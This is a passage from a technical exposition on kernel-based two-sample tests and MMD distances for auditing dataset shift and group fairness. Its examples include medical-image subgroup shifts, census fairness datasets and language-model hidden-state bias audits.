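Chatterjee and Ramdas remove the need for shuffling. They arrange the two samples in pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and compute

T = (1/n) Σ_{i=2}^{n} (1/i) Σ_{j<i} h_ij, where h_ij = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ).

The inner sum estimates the witness function, up to scale, from the earlier pairs and evaluates it on pair i. If the groups have the same distribution, each new pair contributes zero on average, whatever came before. A sum with this property is called a martingale. Dividing it by its estimated standard deviation gives a value that is close to standard normal in large samples, and the test rejects the hypothesis of equal distributions if this value exceeds 1.645. The test needs one calculation, while the permutation test it was compared with used 200 shuffles.

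In simulations with 200 members per group and 10 to 500 features, the null distribution closely matched the normal curve, and the test had slightly less power than the permutation test. When the groups differ, its variance in large samples is 5/4 that of the ordinary estimator, so its standard deviation is 12% larger. The test as described needs groups of equal size, and its result depends on the order of the members, which is usually arbitrary. It therefore suits large domain comparisons better than small demographic groups, where the permutation test takes little computation.

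Ribero and colleagues' 2026 tests keep the permutation step but use f-divergences as the distance. These average a function of the ratio of the two densities, which the tests estimate with kernels. No single divergence performed best across their experiments, so they also combine several into one test. Their error bound shrinks at best in proportion to N^(−1/6), where N is the size of the smaller sample used to estimate the ratio. Halving the bound takes 64 times as much data, compared with four times for the MMD.

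English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026), in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, build a random path from one sample to the other. Each point on the path is a weighted mix of one member of each group, plus noise, and the weight shifts gradually from the first group to the second. If the groups are identical, the path looks the same in both directions, so the test compares the path's distributions at times t and 1 − t. In their experiments it matched or outperformed leading kernel tests. They prove that, with samples of size n, it detects differences between densities as small as order n^(−2s/(4s+d)), the best possible rate for d features and a difference of smoothness s. This proof requires s > 3d/4, though the false alarm guarantee does not. With 512 features, the difference would need more than 384 derivatives, which no analyst could check.

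### Classifiers as tests

A classifier can also test whether the groups differ. The analyst trains it on one half of the data to predict group membership and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the groups are identical and equal in size, each prediction has a 50% chance of being right. For 1,000 held-out members, the standard deviation of the accuracy is then 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level, and 55% gives a p-value of about 0.0008.

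Accuracy is easier to explain than an MMD, but it ignores how confident each prediction is. A more sensitive statistic is the difference between the groups' average classifier scores, before the classifier converts those scores to yes-or-no predictions. This statistic closely resembles the MMD, but it uses an ordinarily trained classifier in place of the witness function.

Results differ on whether tests using deep kernels or tests based on classifier accuracy work better in practice. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues described earlier, the deep kernel clearly did better on images, but a study of medical images found the reverse.

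### Detecting subgroup shifts in medical images

Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, asked whether a manufacturer could detect a change in the mix of patients its system is used on. Such subgroup shifts are hard to detect because every new image looks like some image in the original data. In their experiments, they compared a full dataset (the source) with only one subgroup of it (the target).

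They compared three tests. The first trained a classifier to distinguish source from target and used the difference in average scores. The second used a deep kernel. The third compared the existing diagnostic model's scores for each class using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It needs no training on target data. For each setting, they drew samples of 10 to 500 images from both source and target, repeated this 100 times, and counted rejections at the 5% level. False alarm rates stayed close to 5%, except on handwritten digits, where the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's rate was notably lower. They attribute this to the Bonferroni correction.

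The tissue images came from five hospitals, with 284,219 image patches for training and 100,820 for testing. A tumour detector was right 86% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 76% to 93% depending on the hospital. The classifier reliably detected a shift to any one hospital, and the deep kernel did well with about 50 images or more.

The retinal dataset had 78,126 training, 26,210 validation and 26,150 test images. The table shows the detection rates, with image resolution in pixels. The deep kernel ran only at the lower resolution because its pairwise computations were too computationally demanding at the higher one.

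| Target contains only | Images per sample | Classifier, 512 × 512 | Classifier, 96 × 96 | Deep kernel, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-quality images | 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Lower-quality images | 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Patients with other diseases | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Patients with other diseases | 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Women | 500 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
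| One ethnicity (average) | 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| One ethnicity (average) | 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The classifier also beat the deep kernel at 96 × 96, so resolution does not explain the kernel's weakness. The training objective may explain part of it. Koch and colleagues trained the kernel to maximize MMD² alone, and Liu and colleagues got lower power from that objective than from the criterion J. However, Koch's team had tried a criterion like J in earlier work and found no benefit. The classifier did worse with a shallow network, which lowered its detection rate for 100 lower-quality images from 1.00 to 0.49.

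These tests had trained on tens of thousands of images before they were applied to samples of 100. When the researchers cut the training data to 1%, the detection rates for 100 lower-quality images were 0.72 for the classifier, 0.14 for the deep kernel and 0.03 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

The 2024 follow-up by Koch and colleagues varied the size of the training set. With 500 training and 500 test images, the classifier always detected the shifts in quality and in other diseases. With 1,000 training images, it did not detect the shift to women at all. It needed 30,000 to reach a detection rate of 0.79, and neither of the other tests succeeded. A clinic that sends a few hundred images a month would take years to supply 30,000.

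Shifts to small ethnic groups were easier to detect. The classifier and the deep kernel needed 100 training images for White patients and 500 for African or Asian patients. For Latin American patients, who made up about 70% of the source, the classifier needed 2,000 and the deep kernel failed to detect the shift. Koch and colleagues suggest that a shift to a rare group resembles a shift to entirely new data. The mixture calculation from the camera example is consistent with this. If a subgroup makes up a share w of the source, the squared distance between the source and the subgroup is (1 − w)² times the squared distance between the subgroup and the rest of the source. This factor is 0.09 for Latin American patients, 0.16 for women and 0.81 for patients with other diseases, who were 10% of the source.

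Simpler tests are enough when someone has recorded the attribute. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, describes chi-squared tests on image metadata such as the patient's sex. It also describes a system that requests new labels from experts once a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a shift, so the operator can measure performance directly.

### Significance and size

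A small p-value shows that the groups differ, but it is a poor measure of how much. For example, if the groups are drawn from N(0, 1) and N(0.05, 1), even the best possible classifier would guess a member's group correctly only 51% of the time. With σ = 1, MMD² is 0.00048. That is 6% of the noise with 100 members per group, so the test will rarely detect the difference. With 100,000 per group, it is about 63 times the noise, and 999 shuffles will give a p-value of 0.001, the same as if the means differed by 1.

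A large p-value does not prove that the groups match, because a test can fail to detect a real difference. For example, the retinal tests with 1,000 training images did not detect the shift to women, but those with a larger training set did.

An analyst should report the estimated distance between the groups and its uncertainty beside the p-value. For N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) with 1,000 members each, a 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about 0.034. To argue that a difference is negligible, the analyst can fix a tolerance in advance and check that the whole interval lies below it. The interval relies on a normal approximation, which fails when the true distance is close to zero because the estimate's distribution is then close to the skewed null distribution.

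A detected shift may also be harmless. In the 2023 retinal study, the diagnostic model graded 87.9% of women's images correctly, compared with 86.8% overall, so a shift toward women would slightly raise its accuracy. In the follow-up, the model was less accurate across five disease grades for patients with other diseases than for those without (84% vs. 87%), but it detected more of the cases that needed referral (82% vs. 58%).

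To find out which images produce a rejection, Javanbakhat and colleagues score each image by how much the test statistic falls when they remove it. They tried this on a group of 200 drawings of squares and a second group of 40 squares and 160 ellipses. In the second group, the median ellipse had a positive score and the median square a negative one, as they should, because only the ellipses distinguish the groups. The p-value also rose when they removed the highest-scoring images, but this is weaker evidence for the method because those images were chosen for how much their removal lowers the statistic.

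## What the distance says about predictors built on the features

Most people who compare features across groups care about the predictor that will use those features, such as a model that makes loan decisions. A small MMD limits how differently a predictor can treat the groups, but the limit also depends on the predictor.

### Gaps in average output

Suppose that a predictor f turns a feature vector into a score, and that f belongs to the kernel's RKHS. The gap between its group averages is

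E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)] = ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩ = ‖f‖ · MMD · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between f and the witness function. As shown earlier, the size of the gap can't exceed ‖f‖ · MMD. It is zero when f is perpendicular to the witness function, however large the MMD.

For the groups N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) and a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, the MMD is 0.42. The predictor f = k(0, ·) − k(2, ·) gives positive scores near 0 and negative scores near 2. Its length is √(2 − 2·0.135) ≈ 1.32, so the gap between the groups' average scores is at most 1.32 · 0.42 ≈ 0.55. The average score is 0.45 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the actual gap is 0.45.

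With a linear kernel, the predictors are weighted sums f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, and the limit on the gap is ‖w‖ times the distance between the group means. This is useful for a network's final features because the last layer of most networks computes such a sum plus a constant, which cancels in the gap.

Groups with equal average scores can still receive different decisions. Every linear score has the same average in groups A and B from the first section, but a threshold of 1.5 gives them very different approval rates. A Gaussian kernel detects that difference, but its RKHS excludes many common predictors. Every function in it is continuous and approaches zero far from the origin, while the output of a logistic regression approaches 1 in one direction and a yes-or-no rule jumps from 0 to 1.

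### Guessing the group

A similar bound limits how well a predictor can guess which group a feature vector came from. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct guesses in each group, averaged over the two groups, so guessing at random gives 50%. Ni and Huo (2025), in *Kernel-based Equalized Odds*, consider predictors of the form h(x) = (1 + f(x))/2. When k(x, x) is at most 1, f can be any function in the RKHS of length at most 1. Its values then lie between −1 and 1, so h(x) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability of guessing the second group. The balanced accuracy is

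½(1 − E[h(X)]) + ½E[h(Y)] = ½ + ¼(E[f(Y)] − E[f(X)]) ≤ (2 + MMD)/4.

An MMD of 0.1 therefore limits these predictors to a balanced accuracy of 52.5%. The one that uses the witness function with its sign reversed reaches this limit, so the best classifier of any kind has a balanced accuracy of at least (2 + MMD)/4. A large MMD means that some classifier can predict the group from the features, but a small MMD limits only the predictors in Ni and Huo's class.

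That class is narrow. Suppose that every member of group A has the feature value 0, every member of group B has the value 0.1, and σ = 1. The similarity across groups is exp(−0.005) ≈ 0.995, so

MMD = √(2 − 2·0.995) ≈ 0.1,

and the bound is 0.525. But a rule that guesses B whenever the feature exceeds 0.05 is always right.

The bound doesn't cover the rule because the rule's output changes too quickly. By the inequality for average outputs, a function in the RKHS whose value rises by 1 between 0 and 0.1 must have a length of at least 1/0.1 = 10, and Ni and Huo's class includes only functions of length at most 1. They point out that functions in a Gaussian RKHS can approximate a very wide range of predictors, including neural networks, to any accuracy. However, the approximation may need a very long function, and the bound weakens in proportion to the length. In practice, a later layer with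 large weights can turn a difference of 0.1 into a different decision.

A smaller bandwidth reveals the difference. With σ = 0.01, the similarity across groups is practically zero and the MMD is 1.41. The bound is 0.854, the highest value it can take with a Gaussian kernel, because the predictors in the class are never confident enough to do better on average. However, narrow bandwidths are a poor choice when there are many features, as the earlier noise calculations showed.

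### A distance that covers every classifier

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses total variation, the largest gap in positive rates that any yes-or-no rule can produce between the groups. The gap in approval rates under any approval rule therefore can't exceed the total variation distance. *Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) states that the best possible balanced accuracy for guessing the group is ½ plus half the total variation distance. A distance of 0.05 thus limits every classifier to 52.5% balanced accuracy. If one group always has the value 0 and the other always has 0.1, the distance is 1, and a classifier can guess the group perfectly.

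An analyst cannot establish from samples that total variation is small without making assumptions about the distributions. In the earlier example of a continuous distribution and m² values drawn from it, total variation is 1, although samples of size m from the two usually look alike. The MMD between them is small, and an analyst can estimate it accurately, but a small MMD does not rule out a classifier that distinguishes the two by checking whether a value is one of the m².

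A trained classifier can only give a lower bound on total variation. If its balanced accuracy on new data is 55%, total variation is at least 0.10, apart from sampling error. If it fails to predict the group, a better classifier may still succeed. Madras and colleagues therefore want the adversary that guesses the group to be the strongest possible classifier, since a weak one leads the data owner to underestimate the unfairness. Total variation is easy to estimate only when the features take few distinct values, because the analyst can then count how often each value occurs in each group.

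Total variation is also hard to use as a training penalty. Ni and Huo note that its gradient vanishes when the groups do not overlap. Shen and colleagues use total variation in their guarantees but train with the MMD.

### Why a list of matched averages is not enough

An auditor could instead check a list of requirements, such as equal average scores from several models, equal approval rates at several thresholds and equal means of certain features. *The Pokémon Theorem and other Fairness Impossibility Results* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of this kind can establish that two groups have the same distribution.

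Each requirement is that a test function v have the same average in both groups. If v is in the RKHS, this is equivalent to ⟨v, δ⟩ = 0, where δ = μ_P − μ_Q, which means that δ is perpendicular to v. Suppose the kernel is characteristic and two groups that differ meet all m requirements on a list. Then δ is nonzero and perpendicular to every v on the list. The witness function points in the direction of δ, so it is also perpendicular to every v on the list, and its averages in the two groups differ by the MMD. An auditor who adds the witness function to the list will detect the difference between these two groups, but another pair of differing groups will meet every requirement on the longer list.

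The last step requires that such a pair always exists, and Matsui Smola and Smola prove this by constructing one. Take a distribution P with infinitely many possible values, and choose m + 2 separate regions that each have positive probability. Form the second group by raising or lowering the density of P by a constant percentage within each region. The m requirements and the need for probabilities to sum to 1 give m + 1 linear equations in m + 2 unknown percentages, so they always have a nonzero solution. Scaling this solution down enough keeps all probabilities positive.

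For example, suppose P is uniform between 0 and 3, and the second group only has to have the same mean. One solution is for the second group to have no members between 1 and 2, and a density 50% higher than P's from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. Its mean is still 1.5.

The construction works for any bounded test function, including approval decisions at particular thresholds, which lie outside a Gaussian RKHS. Equal approval rates at a hundred thresholds therefore don't establish that two score distributions are the same. Calibration by group imposes infinitely many requirements, but even these don't establish that two groups have the same features, because they concern only the score and the outcome.

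There are two important exceptions. If the features can take only d values, d − 1 well-chosen requirements are enough. And if the auditor cares only about the average output of linear predictors, it is enough for the means of all d features to be equal. The theorem concerns equality of whole distributions, which many decisions do not require.

Nor does the theorem make lists worthless, since a good list limits how large the remaining MMD can be. Pool the two groups in equal shares, and choose as requirements the m perpendicular directions in the RKHS along which members vary most. Let λ be the variance along the next direction. If the groups meet all m requirements, the witness function is perpendicular to them, so the pooled variance along it is at most λ. The two groups' averages along it differ by the MMD, which by itself contributes (MMD/2)² to that variance. Therefore

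MMD² ≤ 4λ.

With a Gaussian kernel, the variances along all directions sum to at most 1, so λ is at most 1/(m + 1), and MMD² is at most 4/(m + 1). Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no other m directions give a smaller worst case over all differences of this kind.

### How much a list leaves on three datasets

Matsui Smola and Smola measured what share of MMD² such lists miss on three standard fairness datasets. Adult contains census records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants for predicting whether they reoffend, and ACS contains more recent census data, here from California. They used a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth on standardized features. They used half of the rows to determine the directions and the other half to measure how much of the group difference lay outside them.

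| Dataset | Groups | Directions needed to leave 10% of MMD² | Share left by an estimated witness function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men and women | 12 | 0.6% |
| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | 2 | 1.7% |
| ACS | White and non-white respondents | 30 | 4.2% |

Capturing the group difference takes 2 to 30 directions if they are chosen without looking at that difference. The witness function, a single function estimated from the difference, misses almost none of it, and the remainder is about as large as the estimation noise. The number of directions also depends on how the analyst encodes the data. Six were enough when the ACS categories had numeric codes instead of separate yes-or-no columns.

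The worst-case limit is much looser than these results. It rules nothing out until it falls below the total MMD², which happens after 11 directions on Adult, 8 on COMPAS and 39 on ACS.

Auditors are more likely to check feature means than directions in an RKHS. On Adult, matching the means one at a time in the dataset's column order reduced MMD² to 10% of its original value after 34 features. Starting with the feature that differed most between the groups achieved the same reduction after 4 features, but an auditor needs to know the group difference to choose that order.

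In a further experiment, they matched the groups so that every feature had exactly the same average in both. The linear MMD was then zero, and every linear predictor had the same average output in the two groups. A permutation test with a Gaussian kernel still found a difference between the groups on all three datasets, each time with a p-value of 0.001, the lowest possible with 999 shuffles. The estimated MMD² was 23 to 88 times as large as the bias that the matching introduces.

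All these measurements use input features, such as age, hours worked and occupation. The theorem also applies to a network's features, but the numbers may differ, because a network might concentrate the group difference in a few directions or spread it over hundreds.

### Finding the difference with the witness function

Once a test has found a difference, the witness function helps the analyst see what the difference consists of. The analyst can inspect the images with the most extreme values and also compare the values with recorded attributes. In the datasets above, the values correlated most strongly with hours worked in Adult and with age in COMPAS and ACS.

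The analyst should estimate the function on one part of the data and evaluate it on another. Otherwise each member is also compared with itself, which raises its average similarity to its own group. In the earlier example with 512 features and 100 members per group, the true gap between the groups' average values, before division by the MMD, is 0.0006. Reusing the same members adds about 0.0079, 13 times the true gap. Each group's members then tend to get values of the right sign even if the groups are identical.

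Matsui Smola and Smola prove that the estimated witness function differs from the true one by at most

2‖δ̂ − δ‖/MMD,

where δ̂ is the estimate of δ. For comparison, two perpendicular functions of length 1 differ by 1.41. For N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) with σ = 1, the typical error in δ̂ gives a limit of 0.44 with 100 members per group and 0.04 with 10,000. For N(0, 1) and N(0.05, 1), the limit is still 0.84 with 10,000 members per group, although a test of that size usually detects the difference. An analyst can therefore be confident that two groups differ and still have a poor picture of how. Estimating the witness function on two separate halves of the data and comparing the results is a simple check.

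Even an accurate witness function does not identify a cause. In the earlier example where women's and men's scans differed only in their mix of cameras, the witness function for sex is the same as the one for camera. The scans with extreme values would show the difference between the cameras, which an analyst who didn't know about the cameras could easily attribute to sex.

### Audits of language models

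Some recent audits of language models examine hidden states, the vectors a model computes for each token at each layer. Comparing two groups' average hidden states amounts to using the MMD with a linear kernel.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) asked Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google, to approve or deny mortgage applications. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that were identical except for the applicant's name, which was typical of Black Americans in one version and of White Americans in the other. The approval rates were 27.13% and 27.27%, and the model made different decisions for only 22 pairs. But the distance between the two groups' average hidden states at the final token grew from about 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last. It then fell to about 8 in the last layer.

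Approval rates can be equal even when the distance is large, because the difference doesn't affect a predictor perpendicular to it. Much of the distance's growth across layers reflects larger hidden states, since the difference was about 1% of their size both at layer 24, where the distance began to rise, and at layer 46, where it peaked. The drop at the end may also be due to scale. Gemma-3 rescales its last hidden state before computing an output, and a vector taken after that step would be much shorter. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the drop as the model suppressing the difference, but that should have made paired hidden states more similar in direction, and their similarity fell slightly in the last layer.

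To test whether the difference could affect decisions, they added multiples of it to the hidden states of 32 approved applications with White-associated names. At layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the difference turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Making the opposite change to denied applications with Black-associated names had little effect. This shows that the direction can influence decisions, but the intervention was far larger than the change a name produces. The difference is 1% of the hidden state's size, so adding 40 times the difference is a change of about 40%.

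The control used the same procedure on pairs of names from the same racial group. The difference was much smaller, and adding it changed far fewer decisions, which suggests that the original difference reflects more than the use of different words. However, adding the same multiple of a smaller vector also makes a smaller change, so comparing vectors of equal length would better test whether the direction matters. The distance also grew across layers in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, again with nearly equal decisions. The interventions worked mainly on applications with Black-associated names in Qwen2.5 and had no reliable effect in Llama-3.1.

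A probe is a classifier that predicts an attribute from hidden states. A weak result may mean only that few texts carry the attribute. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, tested linear probes for gender, race, religion and age on six language models. They measured the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other. When every text contained an explicit marker such as "man" or "woman", the AUC was 1.000 in all 24 cases. When only 30% of 300 texts contained a marker and the rest were assigned to groups at random, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

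Most of the drop occurs because many texts lack a clear marker. If a share α of texts has one, both texts in a random pair lack it with probability (1 − α)², and the probe can then only guess. An ideal probe ranks all other pairs correctly, so the highest possible AUC is 1 − (1 − α)²/2, or 0.755 when α = 0.3. The MMD falls even faster because unmarked texts have the same distribution in both groups. MMD² is therefore α² times its value for marked texts, or 9% of that value when α = 0.3.

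Hai and Li calculate that with 300 texts, a linear probe can't reliably detect even a very clear marker if fewer than about 5% of the texts contain it. A null result in such an audit therefore provides little information about the model. The same is true of a kernel test, since a smaller α shrinks the distance but leaves the noise about the same.

In the third audit, high similarity between hidden states went with poor accuracy. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave nine open-weight models reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Elle also tested translations of the standard versions into other languages, and copies with random character errors. At the final layer, the hidden states for the AAVE versions had the highest cosine similarity to those for their originals. The AAVE versions also caused the largest loss of accuracy, 3.09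 percentage points, compared with 0.04 to 1.23 points for the other changes.

A linear probe could still identify the dialect from the hidden states with at least 99% accuracy in every model. As in the example of 0 and 0.1, the vectors in each pair can be close together while a small, consistent shift separates the groups almost perfectly. Cosine similarity compares each text with its own counterpart and ignores variation within a dialect, so it doesn't measure the distance between the two groups' distributions. One dialect is enough to refute the claim that similar hidden states guarantee similar accuracy, but it doesn't establish the opposite rule.

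None of the three audits measured a distance between the full distributions of hidden states. Measuring one could reveal effects that cancel in an average. Suppose a change of name moves a feature from −3 to −4 in half of the applications and from 3 to 4 in the other half. The average stays at 0, so the linear distance is zero, but with σ = 1 the Gaussian MMD² is 0.39. Saillenfest and Lemberger applied Gaussian kernels to BERT's features for men's and women's biographies, but their aim was to remove the gender difference.

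A fuller comparison would not necessarily be more sensitive, because with as many features as hidden states have, a Gaussian kernel with a typical bandwidth responds mainly to the mean. Hai and Li also tried classifiers with a Gaussian kernel on the same kind of data. Over 72 combinations of model, attribute and share of marked texts, the linear probe's AUC was higher by a median of 0.068, and it detected the attribute in 69 cases, compared with 46 for the Gaussian version. Their markers shift the mean strongly, which suits a linear probe, so the result might be different for effects that cancel out in the mean. Matched pairs like those in the mortgage study would help, because swapping the names' labels within each pair prevents differences in income and credit score from inflating the test's threshold.

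## Comparing groups with the same outcome when base rates differ

Two groups can have different feature distributions just because an outcome is more common in one of them. Suppose a network reads chest X-rays from groups a and b. Pneumonia scans have the same feature distribution in both groups, and so do healthy scans. If 60% of group a and 40% of group b have pneumonia, the overall distributions still differ, because a larger share of group a's scans show pneumonia. The overall MMD can't distinguish this case from one in which the network represents equally sick patients from the two groups differently. To tell the cases apart, the analyst has to compare members of the two groups who have the same outcome.

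### Splitting the difference

Let p_a and p_b be the base rates, and let μ_{1,a} and μ_{0,a} be the mean embeddings of group a's members with the positive and the negative outcome. Group a is a mixture of the two, so its own embedding is

μ_a = p_a μ_{1,a} + (1 − p_a) μ_{0,a},

and the same holds for group b. Write δ = μ_a − μ_b for the overall difference, δ₁ = μ_{1,a} − μ_{1,b} and δ₀ = μ_{0,a} − μ_{0,b} for the differences within each outcome, and ω = μ_{1,b} − μ_{0,b} for the predictive signal in group b, which is the difference between its two outcomes. Replacing μ_{1,a} by μ_{1,b} + δ₁ and μ_{0,a} by μ_{0,b} + δ₀, and then subtracting μ_b, gives the decomposition that Matsui Smola and Smola use:

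δ = p_a δ₁ + (1 − p_a) δ₀ + (p_a − p_b) ω.

In the X-ray example, δ₁ and δ₀ are zero, so only the last term remains. If the signal has length 0.5, the overall MMD is (0.6 − 0.4) · 0.5 = 0.1. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, a single feature gives a signal of that length if it follows N(0, 1) in healthy scans and N(1.21, 1) in pneumonia scans. A permutation test with 1,000 scans per group would usually detect the overall difference, even though the network represents equally sick patients identically.

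Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, point out that features can reveal group membership simply because they carry information about a disease that is more common in one group. A probe that predicts group membership from the features therefore does not by itself show that the model treats the groups unfairly.

The terms can also cancel. If a network's only feature is a yes-or-no flag and the kernel is linear, each distance is a difference in the share of scans flagged. The table shows two possible flags for the same patients.

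| | Pneumonia scans flagged, a and b | Healthy scans flagged, a and b | All scans flagged, a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 1 | 80% and 80% | 30% and 30% | 60% and 50% |
| Flag 2 | 70% and 80% | 20% and 30% | 50% and 50% |

Flag 1 satisfies separation and has an overall distance of 0.1. Flag 2 satisfies independence, so its overall distance is zero, but it misses more of the pneumonia cases in group a. An analyst who looked only at the overall distance would prefer Flag 2.

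Flag 2's balance also depends on the current base rates. If pneumonia rises to 80% in group a, Flag 2 marks 60% of that group's scans and still 50% of group b's. Flag 1 still satisfies separation. Parikh and colleagues prove this in general for a fixed model, as long as scans with a given outcome keep the same distribution within each group.

The decomposition doesn't determine what percentage of the MMD comes from base rates. Its three terms are vectors, so their lengths needn't add up to the length of δ. A second, equally valid version uses group b's base rate as the weight and group a's signal, and it can attribute a different amount to base rates.

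### Auditing with recorded outcomes

1. Choose one kernel and one bandwidth for the whole audit. The decomposition doesn't hold between distances from different kernels.
2. Estimate the overall distance between the groups.
3. Estimate the distance between the groups separately for each outcome. Test each one by shuffling group labels only among members with that outcome.
4. Estimate the predictive signal in each group.
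5. Reweight the groups to a common base rate and estimate the overall distance again. With a common base rate of 0.5, each pneumonia scan in group a counts 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 times and each healthy scan 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 times.

All of these estimates come from the same ten average similarities. Two groups and two outcomes make four cells, and the analyst needs the average similarity within each cell (excluding comparisons of a scan with itself) and between each of the six pairs of cells. Reweighting removes the base-rate term, so the remaining distance is the length of ½δ₁ + ½δ₀. If this distance falls to the noise level, base rates probably explain most of the overall difference, but the analyst still needs step 3 because δ₁ and δ₀ can cancel.

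Comparing groups within an outcome can leave very small samples. A group of 200 with a base rate of 5% has only ten positive members. For features distributed as N(0, 1) and σ = 1, the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate is 0.002 when comparing 200 members with 10,000, but 0.041 when comparing only the positives, 10 with 500. With so few positives, a within-outcome distance near zero is weak evidence that the groups match.

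The other problem is that the labels may be wrong. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, note that separation requires reliable recorded outcomes, which are not always available. Suppose that 40% of men and 40% of women have pneumonia, and that the features have the same distribution for men and women with the same true pneumonia status, but doctors miss a quarter of the women's cases at random. One in seven women recorded as healthy then has pneumonia. With a signal of 0.5, the distance between the "healthy" men and women is 0.5/7 ≈ 0.07, even though the network represents both sexes in the same way. The overall distance doesn't use the labels and is correctly zero. Biased labels can also hide a real difference.

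### The kernel equalized-odds statistic

Ni and Huo combine the within-outcome differences in one number. They give both groups the outcome shares of one group, here a, and take the MMD between the reweighted groups:

EO = ‖p_a δ₁ + (1 − p_a) δ₀‖.

The first two terms of the decomposition have length |p_a − p_b| · ‖ω‖, so the overall MMD differs from this value by at most EO. With an EO of zero, a base-rate gap of 0.2 and a signal of 0.5, the MMD is exactly 0.1. For a kernel with k(x, x) at most 1, some predictor in the class Ni and Huo consider then has a gap of 0.05 in its positive rates. They conclude that when base rates differ, a designer should minimize EO rather than the overall MMD, because a perfect predictor satisfies separation but violates independence.

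However, the statistic is the length of a sum, so its two parts can cancel when they point in opposite directions. Suppose both groups have a base rate of 0.5. A flag marks 80% of pneumonia scans and 20% of healthy scans in group a, and 70% and 30% in group b. Then δ₁ is 0.1, δ₀ is −0.1, and EO is zero, although the flag works better for group a. Ni and Huo state that minimizing EO enforces both independence and separation when base rates are equal. It does enforce independence, but the flag in this example violates separation even though EO is zero.

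To estimate EO, they suggest resampling members within each outcome until the groups have the same shares. Resampling with replacement puts copies of the same member in the sample, and a copy has a similarity of 1 to its original. These copies bring back the upward bias that the unbiased estimator removes, and the bias is largest in small cells. Combining the ten averages above avoids this bias.

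The statistic is useful as a single penalty that doesn't increase just because base rates differ. The two separate distances are safer for an audit. Ni and Huo's work is theoretical and includes no experiments.

### Outcomes with many values

If the outcome is the amount a borrower repays, or the severity of a disease, hardly any two members share a value and there are no cells to compare. Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic (2026), in *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings*, bring together the methods for this case under the name conditional maximum mean discrepancy. They distinguish three main levels by how much weight each value of the conditioning variable receives. For a yes-or-no outcome with common base rate q, and a kernel on outcomes that is 1 for equal outcomes and 0 otherwise, the levels reduce to simple sums:

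| Level | What it compares in general | Squared distance for a yes-or-no outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operators that map each value to the group's embedding at that value | ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₀‖² |
| 1 | The embeddings at each value, averaged over how common the values are | q‖δ₁‖² + (1 − q)‖δ₀‖² |
| 2 | The joint distributions of features and values, with the values equally common in both groups | q²‖δ₁‖² + (1 − q)²‖δ₀‖² |

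Differences in the two outcomes can't cancel each other at any level, because each is squared. Higher levels give rare outcomes less weight. If 5% of members have the positive outcome, ‖δ₁‖² has a weight of 1 at level 0, 0.05 at level 1 and 0.0025 at level 2. Moskvichev and colleagues recommend level 0 when a difference matters at every value, and higher levels when it matters mainly at common values.

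With a continuous outcome, the analyst estimates a group's embedding at a value c by regression. The estimate is a weighted sum of the members' kernel functions, with most of the weight typically on members whose outcomes are close to c:

β(c) = (K + λnI)⁻¹ k_c.

Here β(c) holds the weights of the n members, K holds the similarities between their outcomes, k_c holds the similarities between their outcomes and c, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls the smoothing. Solving for β(c) takes time proportional to n³, compared with n² for the ordinary MMD. Both groups also need members across the same range of outcomes, because the data can't support a comparison at outcomes that only one group has.

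Ordinary shuffling of the group labels fails as a test when the groups have different outcome distributions, because it mixes those differences into the null distribution. Moskvichev and colleagues instead redraw each member's label at random, using the probability that someone with that member's outcome belongs to group a, and keep the group sizes fixed. This controls false alarms at any sample size if those probabilities are known, but in practice the analyst usually has to estimate them.

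No level was best in all of their simulations. With 100 samples per group, level 0 kept its power in settings where levels 1 and 2 lost some. When they increased the number of dimensions and the noise, level 0 lost power fastest and level 2 slowest. For a yes-or-no outcome, an analyst can avoid choosing a level by reporting ‖δ₁‖ and ‖δ₀‖ separately.

### Why features cannot satisfy both standards

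Fair features would ideally satisfy both independence and separation, so that any predictor built on them would too. Independence requires δ = 0, and separation requires δ₁ = δ₀ = 0. The decomposition then becomes

(p_a − p_b) ω = 0.

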